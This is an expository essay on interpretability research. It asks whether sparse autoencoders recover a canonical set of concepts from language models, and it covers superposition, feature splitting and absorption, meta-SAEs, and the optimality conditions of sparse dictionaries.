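# Whether language models have a canonical set of concept variables

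## What would make a set of concepts canonical?

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It works in layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each later layer works only from the hidden states below it, so anyone who wants to know what information a model has extracted from a sentence has to look there. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined the neurons of a small language model, each of which supplies one number of such a vector, and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

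Researchers who study how these models work internally have therefore looked for directions that represent concepts. A direction is a vector that the model adds to its hidden state when the concept is present. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the hidden state would be roughly the sum of a direction for tennis, one for a championship match, and one for an event in England.

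To put this formally, write h(x) for the hidden state on input x, number the concepts from 1 to M, give concept i the direction aᵢ, and let S(x) be the set of concepts present in x. Then

h(x) ≈ b + Σ aᵢ, summed over the concepts i in S(x),

where b is a constant vector common to all hidden states. Each concept amounts to an on/off variable, a concept variable, which is on when i belongs to S(x). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state a version with strengths: a concept can be present to a greater or lesser degree, at most K of the M concepts are present in any one input, and some function recovers all the strengths from the hidden state alone. Without that last condition, the sum would be a poor account of what the vector represents, because nothing could take it apart again.

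The formula does not specify which concepts to use. It is an open question whether the model determines a single list or whether many lists work equally well.

### More concepts than dimensions

If a hidden state had as many dimensions as there are concepts, every concept could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and each could be read without interference from the rest. Real hidden states typically have a few thousand dimensions, and there are far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap.

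Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, in which two concepts, say tennis and chemistry, share a single dimension. Tennis adds +1 when present and chemistry adds −1. A decoder that reads a positive number as tennis and a negative number as chemistry is right unless both are present, when they cancel and the input appears to contain neither. If each concept is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, the decoder still accounts for about 99 percent of the variance of each concept. A purely linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the concepts are.

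Three concepts can be represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, a suitable decoder can recover it exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. Overlapping directions therefore lose little information only when few concepts are present at once. Methods for finding the concepts rely on this assumption, called sparsity.

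### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the assumption into a training procedure. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that researchers train on a large stock of the model's hidden states. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets negative values to zero. The result, f(h), is a list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number belongs to one latent, and a latent is active on an input when its number is above zero. Each latent also has a learned direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number and adds up the results to get ĥ, the rebuilt hidden state. The list of directions is called the dictionary. Its width is the number of latents,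 and its L0 is the average number active per input.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(f(h))

The squared distance measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the hidden state. S is a penalty that grows as the description becomes less sparse; Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' values. The constant λ weights this penalty, so a higher λ makes the description sparser but the reconstruction worse. Another common design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input. Neither the squared distance nor S measures what a latent means or how the language model later uses the hidden state.

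Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, using 8 billion data points and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They started from the idea that if directions have meanings, there should be some "basic set" of meaningful directions from which the more complex ones derive. They also referred to the model's "true features", in scare quotes, and guessed that a one-layer model has few enough of these for a small dictionary to cover. They said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also treats the weights of an SAE as a dictionary of the model's features. This work led to the hope that a wide enough dictionary would settle on the true list of features, but the latents do not obviously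 settle. As Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a wider dictionary may split "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", or leave a broad latent inactive where a narrower one has absorbed its function.

### Unique, complete and atomic

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there are no variants of it), complete (it leaves out no necessary concept) and atomic (none of its units can be broken into smaller ones).

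*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes. The colour is red, green or blue, and the shape is a circle, a square or a triangle. The hidden state for a blue square is the direction for blue plus the direction for square. One dictionary for this network has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two are active on each input. Another has nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and only one is active on each input. The essay uses the example to warn that an SAE with too many latents might memorise combinations.

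Both dictionaries reconstruct every hidden state perfectly, because the direction of the "blue square" latent is the sum of the directions for blue and square. Their losses therefore differ only in the sparsity penalty. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The six-latent dictionary then uses two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses one latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths, even though it has three more latents, because the loss does not penalize dictionary size.

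Most people would say that "blue" passes the test of atomicity and "blue square" fails it. Each list of concepts can be logically defined from the other, since a blue square is something blue and square, and a blue thing is a blue circle, a blue square or a blue triangle. But the lists differ in how their vectors combine. The direction for "blue square" is a sum of two of the six colour and shape directions, whereas no weighted sum of the nine composite directions gives the direction for "blue" alone, because every composite adds as much shape as colour.

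Outside toy cases, we aren't given the directions, and it is much harder to judge whether a concept is atomic. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis asks whether "dog" is atomic or a compound of the breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" could both be atomic. It gives no answer, and it expresses doubt that the world has a natural decomposition into atomic concepts.

### Canonical for the text, the model or the method

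People may mean different things when they call a set of concepts canonical. They may mean that it is the right set for describing the text. Colour and shape might be canonical in this sense because writers vary them separately, and this would be true even if no language model had been trained on the text.

A claim about the model is stronger, because it requires the model's hidden states to be sums of these directions and later layers to respond to those directions. The model need not share the structure of the text. It might instead store nine unrelated vectors, one for each coloured shape, like entries in a lookup table. It would then have no direction for blue, even though blue is a natural concept for us.

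Finally, a set can be canonical for the dictionary method, meaning that training returns the same list at any width and from any random start. This stability is useful evidence, but a stable method can still misdescribe the model. For example, an SAE could return the nine composites on every run even though the model builds its hidden states from six directions. Leask and colleagues avoid this confusion in their glossary by defining a latent as a learned feature of the SAE, as distinct from a feature of the data.

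Bricken and colleagues recognised part of the problem. An SAE trains on the model's activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on how the network works. They checked this for a latent that is active on Arabic script. When they subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the model, the predictions for tokens in Arabic script got worse. This is good evidence that the model uses what the latent carries, but not that the latent is an atom, because subtracting a "blue square" latent from the network of coloured shapes would also damage its predictions about blue squares. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction when they grade evidence about features. They treat reading a concept's value, identifying the model's own direction for it, and showing that the direction drives behaviour as separate results, and values can be readable even where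 the underlying dictionary is not identifiable.

### A model of text that starts from the list

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model text as generated from binary concept variables C₁ to Cₘ, which may depend on one another statistically. A context fixes the values of some variables, its core concepts, and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the topic as royalty but leaves gender open. The open variables take values with probabilities that depend only on the core concepts. The full set of values then determines the next token, which in this example is "king" for one value of gender and "queen" for the other.

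They call a concept linearly encoded if switching it on, with all other concepts fixed, always moves the model's vector in the same direction. Their main result is that next-token training with gradient descent favours such encodings. They confirmed this in simulations and tested some of its consequences on Meta's LLaMA-2.

This explains why concepts might appear as directions, but it doesn't identify which concepts. It assumes a list, C₁ to Cₘ, stipulated to contain all the concepts relevant to language modelling. How much this assumption matters depends on how many other lists carry the same information.

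### Counting the alternatives

Two on/off concept variables, A and B, distinguish four cases: neither, A only, B only, and both. A lossless recoding is any new pair of on/off variables that still distinguishes all four cases. The new pair also has four settings, so there are 4! = 24 ways to match settings to cases.

Most of the differences are trivial. Swapping the two names, or exchanging on and off for either variable, produces eight versions of every pair, so 24/8 = 3 different pairs remain:

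- {A, B}
- {A, A xor B}
- {B, A xor B}

"A xor B" is on when exactly one of A and B is on. Someone who knows A and A xor B can work out B, because B equals A when the xor is off and differs from A when the xor is on.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) finds three non-trivial ways to write a four-element set as a product, and they are the same three pairs. Three variables distinguish eight cases, which gives 8! = 40,320 matchings. Each triple has 48 trivially different versions, so there are 840 different triples. For four variables, the same calculation gives about 54 billion different sets.

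An example Garrabrant adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why most of these lists seem perverse. A symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. Call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Whether the symbol is grue or bleen is the xor of its colour and its number, so a person could describe every symbol by its colour and its grueness without mentioning its number. Garrabrant's formalism is meant to explain why colour and number are nevertheless more primitive, based on which variables are independent of each other. If colour and number vary independently, and neither is a fair coin flip, then {colour, number} is the only one of the three possible pairs whose members are independent. If both are fair coin flips, the members of every pair are independent, so independence can't single out {colour, number}.

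The assumptions in Jiang and colleagues' model favor some lists of concepts over others. Suppose royalty and gender are replaced by royalty and "royalty xor female". A context that settles gender but leaves royalty open settles neither variable on the new list, so its set of core concepts is empty. Since only core concepts matter in the model, the context would have to be treated as uninformative, even though it settles gender. The recoded list therefore violates the model's assumptions. But this result depends on an assumption about which contexts occur in text, so it bears on which concepts are canonical for the text. One would still have to show that a trained model's hidden states follow them.

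### What linear readability removes

Hidden states add a constraint that logic does not. Suppose a model adds direction a to its hidden state when A is true and direction b when B is true. If a and b are not parallel and the constant vector is zero, the four possible hidden states are 0, a, b and a + b, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

| Case | Hidden state | A xor B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
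| Neither | 0 | off | off |
| A only | a | on | off |
| B only | b | on | off |
| Both | a + b | off | on |

A straight line can separate the corners where A is on from those where it is off, and the same is true of B. No straight line separates a and b from 0 and a + b, so no linear readout gives A xor B. The sum formula also fails for the list {A, A xor B}. When A and B are both on, A is the only listed variable that is on, so its direction must be a + b. When only B is on, the xor is the only listed variable that is on, so its direction must be b. When only A is on, both listed variables are on, so the formula gives a + 2b, but the hidden state is a.

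All of this depends on the model. If a network used another dimension to represent whether A and B differ, the xor would be readable too, and there would be some reason to include it on the list.

"A and B" passes the linear readability test because a straight line can separate the corner a + b from the other three states. It can't replace B in a list of two variables, because A and "A and B" don't determine B when A is off. But it can be part of a longer list, such as "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A", with directions a + b, a and b. At most one of these variables is on at a time, each has a linear readout, and together they reconstruct all four hidden states exactly. The nine coloured shapes are the same construction with three values instead of two. Linear readability therefore rules out grue-like concepts but keeps composites, which an SAE's sparsity penalty prefers.

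Varied inputs count against composite concepts. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the single word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until that person sees a tree without a sidewalk. Peng and colleagues prove that only one sparse dictionary is efficient when the inputs contain a rich enough set of combinations. The coloured shapes do not meet this condition, since no shape in the example is both red and green.

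## What happens to the concepts as the dictionary grows?

If a model has a canonical set of concepts and SAEs can find it, the list of latents should stop changing once the dictionary is wide enough. Bricken and colleagues made a similar conjecture. They supposed that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealized set of features, and that a narrower dictionary covers roughly the same concepts with less specific latents. A small dictionary would then summarize the full list, and the exact width would matter less than one might think.

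Their clearest example is base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent is active on base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents together cover the same tokens. One is mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious rule until they noticed that it responds strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It favours base64 strings that encode ASCII, which is ordinary readable text. Its strongest examples contain stretches that decode to ASCII, unlike those of the other two. The dictionary of 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

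This is feature splitting, and at least some of it follows real differences in what the model predicts. The digit latent, for example, gives much less support to digits as the next token than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from how text is tokenized. Two adjacent digits would normally form a single token, so the token after a digit token is likely to be something else. Latents for the word "the" also differ in the next tokens they support. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose supports generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a wider dictionary has a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning texts that supports "dataset" and "classifier".

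Bricken and colleagues traced their latents for technical writing across three dictionary widths and found that latents both split and merge as the dictionary widens. Splitting alone would arrange the latents at different widths in a tree, with each broad latent at the root of its own branch. Merging is harder to reconcile with the idea that a small dictionary summarises a large one, because a merged latent doesn't belong under any single broad latent.

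### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

A wider dictionary could contain finer versions of what the narrow one already had, or things the narrow one missed. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these cases apart. An SAE's output is a sum over its active latents, so researchers can add a latent from another SAE or remove one without retraining.

They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on the hidden states at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They also used two SAEs of widths 16,384 and 32,768 from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. For each pair of SAEs, the method works as follows.

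1. Take each latent in the wider SAE and compare its direction with every direction in the narrower one. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Keep the highest value.
2. If this value is below a threshold, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the narrower SAE one by one, and measure the reconstruction error.
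4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrower SAE that it resembles. Swap each linked group as a whole, putting in the wider SAE's latents and taking out their counterparts.

The last step requires a swap because adding a reconstruction latent without removing the latents it replaces makes the error worse. The stitched SAE then represents the same information twice, and its output overshoots.

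Leask and colleagues based the thresholds on data. They added each latent of the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one separately and saw that latents with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to lower the error, while more similar ones tended to raise it. For the Gemma SAEs, the change came at about 0.4. Neither number is special, and the coloured shapes show how rough such a cut-off can be. The direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, to both "blue" and "square", so it would just count as a reconstruction latent. A compound of three equal parts, such as "large blue square", would have a similarity of about 0.58 to each part and would count as novel, even if the narrower dictionary already had all three. The drop in error when a latent is added is therefore better evidence that it brings something new.

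### What small dictionaries leave out

Leask and colleagues found 657 latents in the 1,536-wide SAE that had no close match in the 768-wide one. Adding all of them to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the narrower SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On inputs where this latent is active, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher. They found the same pattern on average across all 657 latents.

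These 657 latents are 43 percent of the wider dictionary, far more than one would expect from chance differences between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94 percent of the latents in one SAE had a close match in the other.

Novel latents are evidence that the smaller SAE is incomplete. If the 768-wide SAE had described "make sure" in coarser terms, its output would already contain most of that direction on the relevant inputs, and adding the new latent would have made the reconstruction overshoot, raising the error. The error fell instead, so the 768-wide SAE was missing that information.

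| Width (GPT-2 small) | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The table gives Leask and colleagues' measurements for all eight GPT-2 SAEs. From a width of 3,072 upwards, the number of active latents hardly changes, but the error keeps falling, and the last doubling of width still removes about 6 percent of it. The information the SAEs miss also affects GPT-2's predictions. When Leask and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the rebuilt hidden states, the narrowest SAE preserved 91.5 percent of the model's predictive performance and the widest preserved 98.0 percent, measured against a baseline that sets the hidden state to zero.

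None of this contradicts the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues. They expected narrow dictionaries to lack detail, although "make sure" seems to be missing altogether. A supporter of the conjecture could reply that we should keep widening the dictionary until nothing is missing. Whether that would produce a canonical list depends on what else enters the dictionary as it grows.

The 1,536-wide SAE has an error about 18 percent lower than the 768-wide one, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement, and most of the rest has to come from the swaps taken together. The effect of a single swap is less clear. Leask and colleagues write that swaps improve the reconstruction on average, but they also note in an appendix that swapping generally increases the error. Both could be true if a few swaps help a great deal. Swaps almost always lower L0, which means the wider SAE conveys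 similar information with fewer active latents.

Some of these swaps are splits, in which two more specific latents replace one. In others, a latent in the larger SAE is close to several latents in the smaller one. For example, a "blue square" latent might be close to both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign of composition, the merging of separate concepts into one latent, and built a second method to look for it.

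### Taking wide latents apart

The second method is to train an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of on hidden states. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each direction as a sum of a few directions of its own, which Leask and colleagues call meta-latents. If the dictionary contained the nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could learn the three colours and the three shapes, and describe each of the nine directions as the sum of a colour and a shape.

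They trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on each direction, and explained 55.47 percent of the variance of the directions. Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent that is active on references to Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

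To check that these were more than a few good examples, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. It first wrote a description of each latent and meta-latent. Then, given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, it had to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It was right for 73 percent of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

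This shows that the parts are related to the whole, but the test is fairly easy. The four wrong answers were random latents, so "sports" and "Ireland" would be enough to pick out the rugby latent even if they described it poorly. The test is also slightly circular, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description after seeing the latents that activated it, including the one GPT-4o-mini later had to identify.

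The meta-latents also closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained on GPT-2's hidden states, and this comparison doesn't depend on descriptions. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the latents of a wide dictionary can be described, at least approximately, as combinations of latents from a narrow one.

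### Does a partial decomposition show that a latent is not atomic?

Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are often not atomic, but the meta-latents leave 45 percent of the variance unexplained. In the example of the coloured shapes, nothing is left unexplained. The Einstein latent, however, may contain something specific to Einstein that no combination of "German", "scientist" and "famous" supplies. The model might well then have an atom for Einstein, which the SAE has combined with several other concepts in a single latent. "Einstein" would still belong on the canonical list, even though the latent would be a compound.

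A partial decomposition can make a component look like a compound. Suppose we build the direction for "blue" out of the nine coloured shapes, by adding "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". The sum contains three units of blue and one unit of each shape. Scaled to fit as well as possible, it accounts for 75 percent of the squared length of the blue direction. This is higher than the meta-SAE's average, yet blue is not a compound of three coloured shapes, and the only sign of the mistake is the 25 percent left unexplained.

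A good reply is that the meta-SAE describes 49,152 directions with 2,304 meta-latents, fewer than one for every twenty, whereas the backwards decomposition uses nine directions to describe six. The 55 percent figure is also too high to be luck. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and by a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 percent of a random vector. The wide dictionary's directions clearly share a lot of structure.

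However, this common structure could arise in two ways. The model might add the same "German" direction to its hidden state whenever it processes a reference to Einstein or Beethoven. Or it might have a separate direction for each of them, and the two might lie close together because the names call for similar predictions. Bricken and colleagues suggested the second explanation for the clusters of similar latents in their dictionaries. If it is right, a meta-latent for German things would be roughly the average of a group of nearby directions, and the model would never add it separately. The reconstruction figures are consistent with both explanations. One could distinguish them by changing only the German component and checking whether the model's predictions about nationality change while its other predictions about Einstein stay the same.

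The meta-SAE gives good evidence that wide dictionaries contain many latents with overlapping content, and it makes composition the natural explanation for a case like rugby. It doesn't prove that any particular latent is a compound or that the meta-latents are atoms, and the "science and scientists" meta-latent hardly looks like an atom.

### Latents with gaps in them

The experiments so far compare dictionaries with one another. Chanin and colleagues instead compared them with a property whose correct value is known for every input, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, a few solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns, from labelled examples,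 a direction that separates one class from the rest. They used the probes' answers as the ground truth for what can be read from the hidden state.

For each letter, they searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched the probe. There was usually one obvious candidate, or at most a few. But no SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but were also inactive on many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, the letter latents were active on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

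Some of the missed words have a harmless explanation. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a lowercase l. This is the same kind of splitting as in the base64 example, and combining the two latents recovers the concept "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues found that such splits are more common at lower L0, so dictionary width is not their only cause.

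Other gaps, known as feature absorption, are more troubling. For example, one SAE at layer 3 has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, is 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. It is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a different latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But on "short" it is active at about five times the main latent's usual strength, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

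Two interventions confirmed that the contribution affects the model's output. Chanin and colleagues first set individual latents to zero on the word "short" and measured how far the model's score for the letter S dropped relative to its average score for the other letters. The drop was more than 6 for the "short" latent and well below 0.5 for every other latent. They then removed the component along the probe's direction from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the experiment. Removing what remained of the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short" therefore depended on the component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

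Absorption is a problem for anyone who reads a dictionary as a list of concepts. A researcher who looks at the main latent's strongest examples will see words beginning with S and label it accordingly. That label wrongly implies that the latent fires on "short", and the researcher could not discover the error from those examples.

### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first identified all the latents that jointly track a letter, so that a harmless split like the one for L would not count as absorption. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of those latents. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was somewhat similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the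 number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern across layers. The width comparison covers only two sizes, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so we can't tell from it what happens in much larger dictionaries. Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs and in SAEs trained for the paper on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

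These rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent is weakly active instead of inactive. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer, so changes at the word's position have little effect.

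The gaps affect how well a model can be edited. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a random one. With the best SAEs, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. An L0 between 75 and 150 worked best, and SAEs with 16,000 latents worked better than wider ones with 65,000.

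### Is "starts with S" one of the model's concepts?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists absorption and splitting among the failure modes of SAEs. Absorption is a failure if the aim is to detect words that start with S, but it is a failure to find the model's own concepts only if "starts with S" is one of them. The probe can't establish that, because it shows only that the property is linearly readable, which is also true of composites such as "blue square".

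The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the model's answer depends on the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. But as with the latent for Arabic script, this doesn't make the direction a unit of the model. The model could have a separate direction for each word, and the directions for words that start with S could share a component. A probe would pick up this shared component, and removing it would damage the model's spelling, even if the model never added "starts with S" as a separate concept.

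Bricken and colleagues interpreted a similar case in the opposite way. Their small dictionaries had latents that were active on a single token in any context, such as the letter P at the beginning of a longer word. They found this strange, because a model can predict what usually follows a given token without using the neurons they were studying. In larger dictionaries, many narrower latents replaced the one for P, each active on P in a different context and each with its own effect on the predictions. They concluded that the model had never learned a single feature for P, and that the broad latent had merged several features because the dictionary had too few entries. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, treat the broad concept as real and the narrow latent as having absorbed part of it. P as a token is not the same thing as a first letter, so both could be right about their own case. But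 in both cases, a broad latent gives way to narrower ones, and we can't tell from the dictionaries alone which level the model uses.

### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues found no width at which an SAE gives a unique and complete list of atoms, so they recommend training SAEs of several widths and using whichever works best for the task. They measured how well a single latent could do the tasks in eight datasets, such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews or identifying the language of a text. Width had no consistent effect across the datasets. In another test, they removed up to 50 latents associated with one class of text and checked whether this made that class hard to detect without affecting detection of the others. Wider SAEs tended to do worse at this, though not at every step up in width.

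They acknowledge that their methods can't predict which dictionary width a task needs. They studied only two language models, and their widest dictionary was much smaller than the largest others have trained. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they suggest looking for them with something other than a larger SAE.

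## Do sparse dictionaries split concepts because the model does?

If latents split or develop gaps because the model itself has no fixed set of concepts, then widening a dictionary will never produce a canonical list. But the splits and gaps could also come from the SAE's loss, which favours any description that needs less latent activity. To separate the two explanations, we can build hidden states from a fixed list of concepts. Even then, the loss favours a different list.

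### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model has a direction d for "dog" and a direction l for "labrador". These directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Every labrador is a dog, so only three hidden states are possible: 0 when there is no dog, d for a dog of another breed, and d + l for a labrador. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each concept. On a labrador, both latents activate at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

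Shi and colleagues describe a way to change this dictionary gradually, based on the argument in "A is for Absorption". A number δ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the dog direction moves into the labrador latent.

| | Dog latent | Labrador latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | d | l + δd |
| Strength on another breed | 1 | 0 |
| Strength on a labrador | 1 − δ | 1 |

On a labrador, the two latents add up to (1 − δ)d + (l + δd) = d + l, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the penalty, 2 − δ, falls as δ increases. At δ = 1, the dog latent is inactive on labradors and the labrador latent supplies both directions. This is absorption, and it gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent. If 8 percent of inputs contain another breed and 2 percent a labrador, moving from δ = 0 to δ = 1 lowers the average penalty from 0.12 to 0.10.

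But the labrador latent's direction gets longer as δ grows, and many SAEs require every direction to have length 1. Under that rule the labrador latent needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), so the strengths for a labrador add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls steadily as δ grows, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

As Shi and colleagues note, the construction covers only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. But Chanin and colleagues found that training produces absorption. They built inputs from four concepts at right angles, the first present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed only the pattern of co-occurrence, so that the second concept appeared only with the first, at the same overall rate.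 The second concept's latent absorbed the first concept's direction, and the first concept's latent did not activate on inputs containing both. The other two latents stayed correct.

Splitting can also occur when there are no finer concepts to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues (2025), in which the data are scattered randomly around two centres in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents help reconstruct the scatter, even though it has no structure.

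Something similar may happen in language models. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small tracks the order of two names in a sentence, a variable with only two possible values. The SAE spread this information over at least ten latents, most of which were active on different small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

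### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet for any data. He leaves out the encoder and lets the latents take any non-negative strengths, chosen separately for each input. The loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the L1 penalty, and every dictionary direction has length 1.

At an optimum, no small change lowers the loss. One possible change is to take a latent k and mix a little of the other latents' activity into its own. How this affects the reconstruction depends on the angles between the directions. How it affects the penalty depends on what the other latents do while k is off, because a mixture that would push k below zero has to come with an increase in k's strength everywhere. For no mixture to pay, the cosines between k's direction and the others, with their signs reversed,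 must be a weighted average of the normalised activity on inputs where k is off. As a formula,

−cos θₖ ∈ Conv { z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ / |min z̄| : zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }

The left side lists the reversed cosines, one for each latent. On the right, z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ lists the activity of all the latents on input i, after subtracting each latent's mean. Dividing each latent's values by the size of its lowest one puts the latents on the same scale, where a latent that is off has the value −1 and each latent averages 0 over all inputs. Conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages.

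Let k be the "dog" latent. When it is off, the input contains no labrador, so the "labrador" latent is −1 on every such input, and any weighted average of these values is also −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so "dog" and "labrador" must have the same direction. The condition fails in this way for any pair in which one latent is active only when the other is, whatever the model's own directions are.

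Mutually exclusive latents pass the test. Suppose labradors, poodles and beagles each appear in 10 percent of inputs, never together, and each breed has its own latent, with all the directions at right angles. Let k be "labrador". Its cosines with "poodle" and "beagle" are 0, so we need a weighted average of inputs in which both have the value 0. A breed has the value 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 when present and −1 when absent. If we give poodles a weight of 10 percent, beagles 10 percent and inputs without a dog 80 percent, the average for both breeds is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Dorrell shows that exclusive categories pass at any angles if at least half of all inputs contain none of them. Independent concepts, such as colour and shape, also pass, because each can still take its full range of values when the other is switched off.

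This explains why splitting and absorption go together, since both turn a hierarchy into a set of exclusive latents. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with one latent per breed, while absorption keeps the "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting with a leftover category.

### How trained SAEs compare

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on the hidden states of GPT-2 small at layer 8. He found no violations in about 14 million pairs formed from the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, and none in sampled sets of up to 100 latents.

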